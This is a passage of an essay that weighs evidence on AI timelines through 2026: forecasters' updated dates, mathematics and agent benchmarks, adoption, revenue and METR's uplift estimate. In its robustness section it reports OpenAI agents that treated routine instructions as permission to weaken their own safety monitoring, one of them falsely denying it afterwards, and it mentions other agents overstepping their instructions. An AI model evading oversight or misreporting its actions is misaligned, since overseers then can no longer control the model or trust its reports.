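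Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck, and it works about 30 times faster. Even if it is no better than a person at Newman's ten activities, it finishes them 30 times faster, which raises the limit on the speedup from 100 times to 3,000. Greenblatt thought the serious obstacle was computing power. He guessed that much better research taste could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful, because the best employees at AI companies already seemed about ten times better at using it than the median employee. That guess extrapolates far beyond any human researcher, and Greenblatt thought the speedups in *AI 2027* were too high.

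Newman accepted the correction in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrawing his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He said he might instead expect the milestones themselves to take longer. Lifland had argued that months-long coding projects are full of vague intermediate steps that are hard to grade, so AI would not master them long before it mastered other loosely defined work. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would be close to AGI, and that people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. He had made much the same point to Greenblatt in January.

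The argument therefore returned to how quickly AI improves at messy tasks whose answers are hard to check, which is the central condition in Newman's signs. He also wanted someone to list every activity involved in making a new model, including collecting data and designing tests, and to track how many of them AI was speeding up and by how much. A modest gain across a steadily growing range of activities would weaken his objections, but a large gain on only a few would not impress him.

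Newman had also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for the law. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that their experience had been the opposite, since their median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years. Newman accepted this as valid evidence but still found the large speedups hard to believe, and he admitted that his intuition might be wrong.

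### How forecasters' dates have moved

During 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

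The dates became slightly earlier again in August, when the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on uplift and company revenue, which gave similar answers. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for that update, gave an automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. All these forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

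A much larger panel gave far later dates for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Both dates would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't happen this century.

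Neither milestone is AGI as Newman defines it. An automated coder could arrive while people still do most other work. The panel's definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person, which makes it easier to meet than Newman's, but it also requires AI to outperform most professionals. Different definitions probably explain only part of the gap, since one of the *AI 2027* forecasters already expected AGI by about 2031.

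In a forecast that was easier to check, the panel expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

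## What have the signs shown since January 2025?

By December 2026, the signs were mixed. AI had improved on problems with checkable answers about as quickly as Newman's fast scenario required, and agents could finish much longer tasks than before. But AI's judgement was still poor, most workplaces were adopting it gradually, and no AI system had clearly achieved continuous learning.

| Sign | Points to | Main reason |
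|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Fast on checkable problems, slow on judgement | Near-perfect mathematics scores; weak results on choosing research |
| Work outside the chat window | Neither | Success on freelance projects, but with the material supplied |
| Robustness | Neither | Better reliability, but agents still overstep their instructions |
| Agents | Fast | Success on tasks that take people many hours |
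| Long tasks | Fast on ability, unclear on use | Tests measure what AI can do more than what people ask of it |
| Beyond early adopters | Slow | A quarter of US businesses use AI |
| Larger model | Neither | No clear leap across many fields that came from size |
| Data-centre spending | Weakly fast | No sign of a pullback |
| Breakthroughs | Slow | No clear advance in continuous learning |

### Reasoning and judgement

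When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. This is roughly the superhuman score Newman had in mind, though he had hoped to see it in 2025. It is weak evidence for the fast scenario because FrontierMath scores also keep rising in the slow one.

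AI's solutions to open problems are more impressive, since nobody knew the answers in advance. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Ruthenis had worried that a model could solve hard mathematics by producing candidate proofs until one passed, but this result is hard to explain that way.

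AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a mid-January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found this less clear.

All these are still encapsulated tasks. A conjecture contains everything needed to work on it, and other people can check the proof. Newman's more important condition was that the gains spread to tasks without clear answers, where results have been much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.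 The article, like Newman's slow scenario, attributes this to the limits of reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction.

A test called TASTE measures that kind of choice more directly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. With so few pairs, 60 percent is only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is too small to show that models are getting worse at this, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in mathematics.

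### Agents and long tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean the model works for 27 hours. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

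One of Newman's signs of a fast path was that agents could handle tasks of several hours and seemed likely to progress to tasks of months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours, so at the current pace models would handle month-long tasks around September 2027. On this measure, the sign clearly points to the fast scenario. *Hurtling through 2026* also predicted a time horizon for the end of the year, which already looked too low by early March.

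The measure has limits. Few employers would accept an agent that fails half the time, and horizons at 80 percent reliability are much shorter. Most of the tasks also involve software. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and were improving on work that is harder to score. The evaluations that METR's staff rejected suggest models started from a low level on that harder-to-score work.

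The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent thirteen months later, and gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

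This is the best evidence that AI's gains extend beyond mathematics and code, because an architect's drawing has no single right answer. But a freelance client has already decided what to make, and supplies a brief and the necessary files. An agent drafting Newman's marketing campaign would have to find the material inside the company. The client's role may also explain why AI does so well here and so badly on TASTE, since carrying out a project well takes different skills from deciding which project is worth doing.

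### Robustness

The public evidence on robustness is mostly about agents overstepping. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. A few days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

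These failures matter to anyone thinking of giving an agent more freedom, but they don't show whether models have become harder to fool, since no outsider was trying to trick the agents. A count of incidents doesn't show a trend either, because people use agents far more than in 2025, and the number of failures could rise even as the rate falls.

### Adoption and revenue

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The overall share is rising gradually, but it is already above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect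 on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. These findings are close to the gradual, uneven adoption in Newman's slow scenario.

Revenue gives a different impression. In spring 2026, Newman reviewed how accurate *AI 2027* had been so far and observed that businesses could find it hard to integrate AI into their work. Lifland replied that such anecdotes should carry little weight compared with AI companies' revenue growth, which suggested that many businesses were integrating AI quickly. Kokotajlo added that revenue had exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027* and reflected AI's real-world ability fairly directly.

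Newman agreed that revenue deserved a lot of attention. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year, which he considered extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied. He thought the gap was consistent with integration problems and with weaknesses that benchmarks miss. The combined figure had reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

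Both sides could be right, because a minority of companies, especially software companies, could produce most of the revenue by using AI very heavily while most workplaces barely change. Fast revenue growth is therefore good evidence that AI is valuable to its heaviest users, but weak evidence that it has spread beyond early adopters.

### Scale, spending and breakthroughs

Newman asked for a leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in a model that was better in many areas at once because it was larger. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, improved only modestly on GPT-4o by comparison. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a better candidate. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend,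 but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A jump in one field doesn't meet Newman's test, and developers rarely publish the size of their models, so it is hard to attribute gains to size.

Spending on AI has kept growing. In November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier, with about 93 percent of it coming from data centres, according to Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, but customers who were losing confidence probably wouldn't double their orders. The pullback that Newman thought possible in the slow scenario hasn't happened, though it still could.

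The evidence for the fast scenario is weakest on breakthroughs. Newman looked for at least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably one that enabled continuous learning. No public advance clearly qualifies, and developers still deliver most improvements by releasing new models. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that 2026 would probably bring a satisfying solution to continuous learning. Even *AI 2027* does not have it until early 2027, according to one of the scenario's forecasters.

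Newman's footnote allows gradual improvement to count as a breakthrough if it crosses an important threshold, so the growth in time horizons might count in favor of the fast scenario. But if any large gain can be a breakthrough, the breakthrough sign adds little to the sign about agents.

### How much has AI sped up AI research?

Newman set uplift aside because he doubted outsiders could see it. In 2026, two attempts to estimate it gave very different impressions.

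In February, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with what had happened by the end of 2025. It found that progress on the forecast's numerical predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The figure for uplift was only 17 percent, which Newman took to mean that AI was providing 17 percent of the expected uplift. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, and thought the overall figure relied too heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

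Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent described a rate of progress, and that most of the shortfall came from a change in the starting point. They published *AI 2027* before seeing a METR study that found AI slowed programmers down, and later concluded that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. They estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

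As an invented example, suppose the forecasters had put uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and expected it to reach 1.6 by the end of the year, but now believe it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift gained the full 0.3 they expected if measured from the corrected starting point, but only 0.05, or 17 percent of the expected gain, if measured from the original one. Kokotajlo described the real case similarly, saying that the line had about the expected slope but was lower throughout.

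Lifland somewhat confusingly called the pace "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83 percent of the predicted pace, although he had just been explaining why the number was so low. The correction removes most of the evidence that uplift was growing slowly, but uplift was still lower than *AI 2027* had supposed. The data were also poor. One reader mentioned that reported speedups from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

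Newman accepted the corrections and amended his post. He had also written that his own "it's complicated" view and the "explosive" view behind *AI 2027* made the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrived. Lifland objected that this claim, taken literally, meant nobody could learn anything about which view was right before then, even though Newman spent much of his post trying to do that. Lifland expected plenty of evidence to appear, but no "obvious smoking guns", and worried that people would fail to change their minds. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the predictions did not differ much.

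One of Newman's readers pointed out that *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, so the accuracy of its predictions for the first period does not show that the leap will follow. The AI Futures Project had warned in February that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to tell with high confidence whether the leap would begin in 2027.

The second estimate came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

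METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In proportional terms, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They published within days of METR's assessment and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

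An uplift of 1.7 is still within Newman's slow scenario and the limit Ruthenis had suggested. But in the slow scenario, uplift is still about two in 2035, and Anthropic came close to that level in less than two years, with no apparent bottleneck. If uplift keeps rising through 2027, that will be strong evidence for the fast scenario.

METR's estimate calls for caution. It covers one company, and the doubling is based on an index that combines benchmark scores, which favour the checkable tasks that AI does best. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the time horizons. At the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, AI would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but public models were far short of that in November. The companies' internal models may be well ahead of their public ones, AI may need less ability on long tasks to speed up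 research than the forecasters assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. So the public now has an independent estimate of uplift, which is more than Newman expected, but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

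### Newman's own assessment

Newman judged his own scenarios in a comment under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The comment is in a copy of the page saved on 30 August 2026 but not in one saved on 28 July, so he probably wrote it in August. A reader had suggested that AI had become far more reliable but was still brittle, had poor research taste, and still gained less and less from extra time on a problem. The reader thought AI might be getting closer to automating scientific research but not much closer to a more humanlike general intelligence.

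Newman mostly agreed. He thought events were closer to his fast scenario than his slow one, but "definitely not in my full-on fast scenario". He said AI was certainly in the "awkward intermediate period" he had described, so his verdict depends on how quickly AI gets through it.

He also thought that the most impressive results, including those in mathematics, always came with "important asterisks". AI seemed to succeed only on certain kinds of problems, or without the deep insight a human proof might offer. There had been good reason for caution. Around the start of 2026, for example, an apparent AI solution to one of Erdős's problems had turned out to be in the published literature already.

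The first of these reservations soon looked weaker. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain basic computing problems can be solved. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The improvement in speed is tiny, but theorists had built many other results on the assumption that none was possible. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Newman's original post had quoted Jack Morris's joke that AI might prove the hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston.

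His second reservation, about insight, is harder to answer with more proofs. In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.
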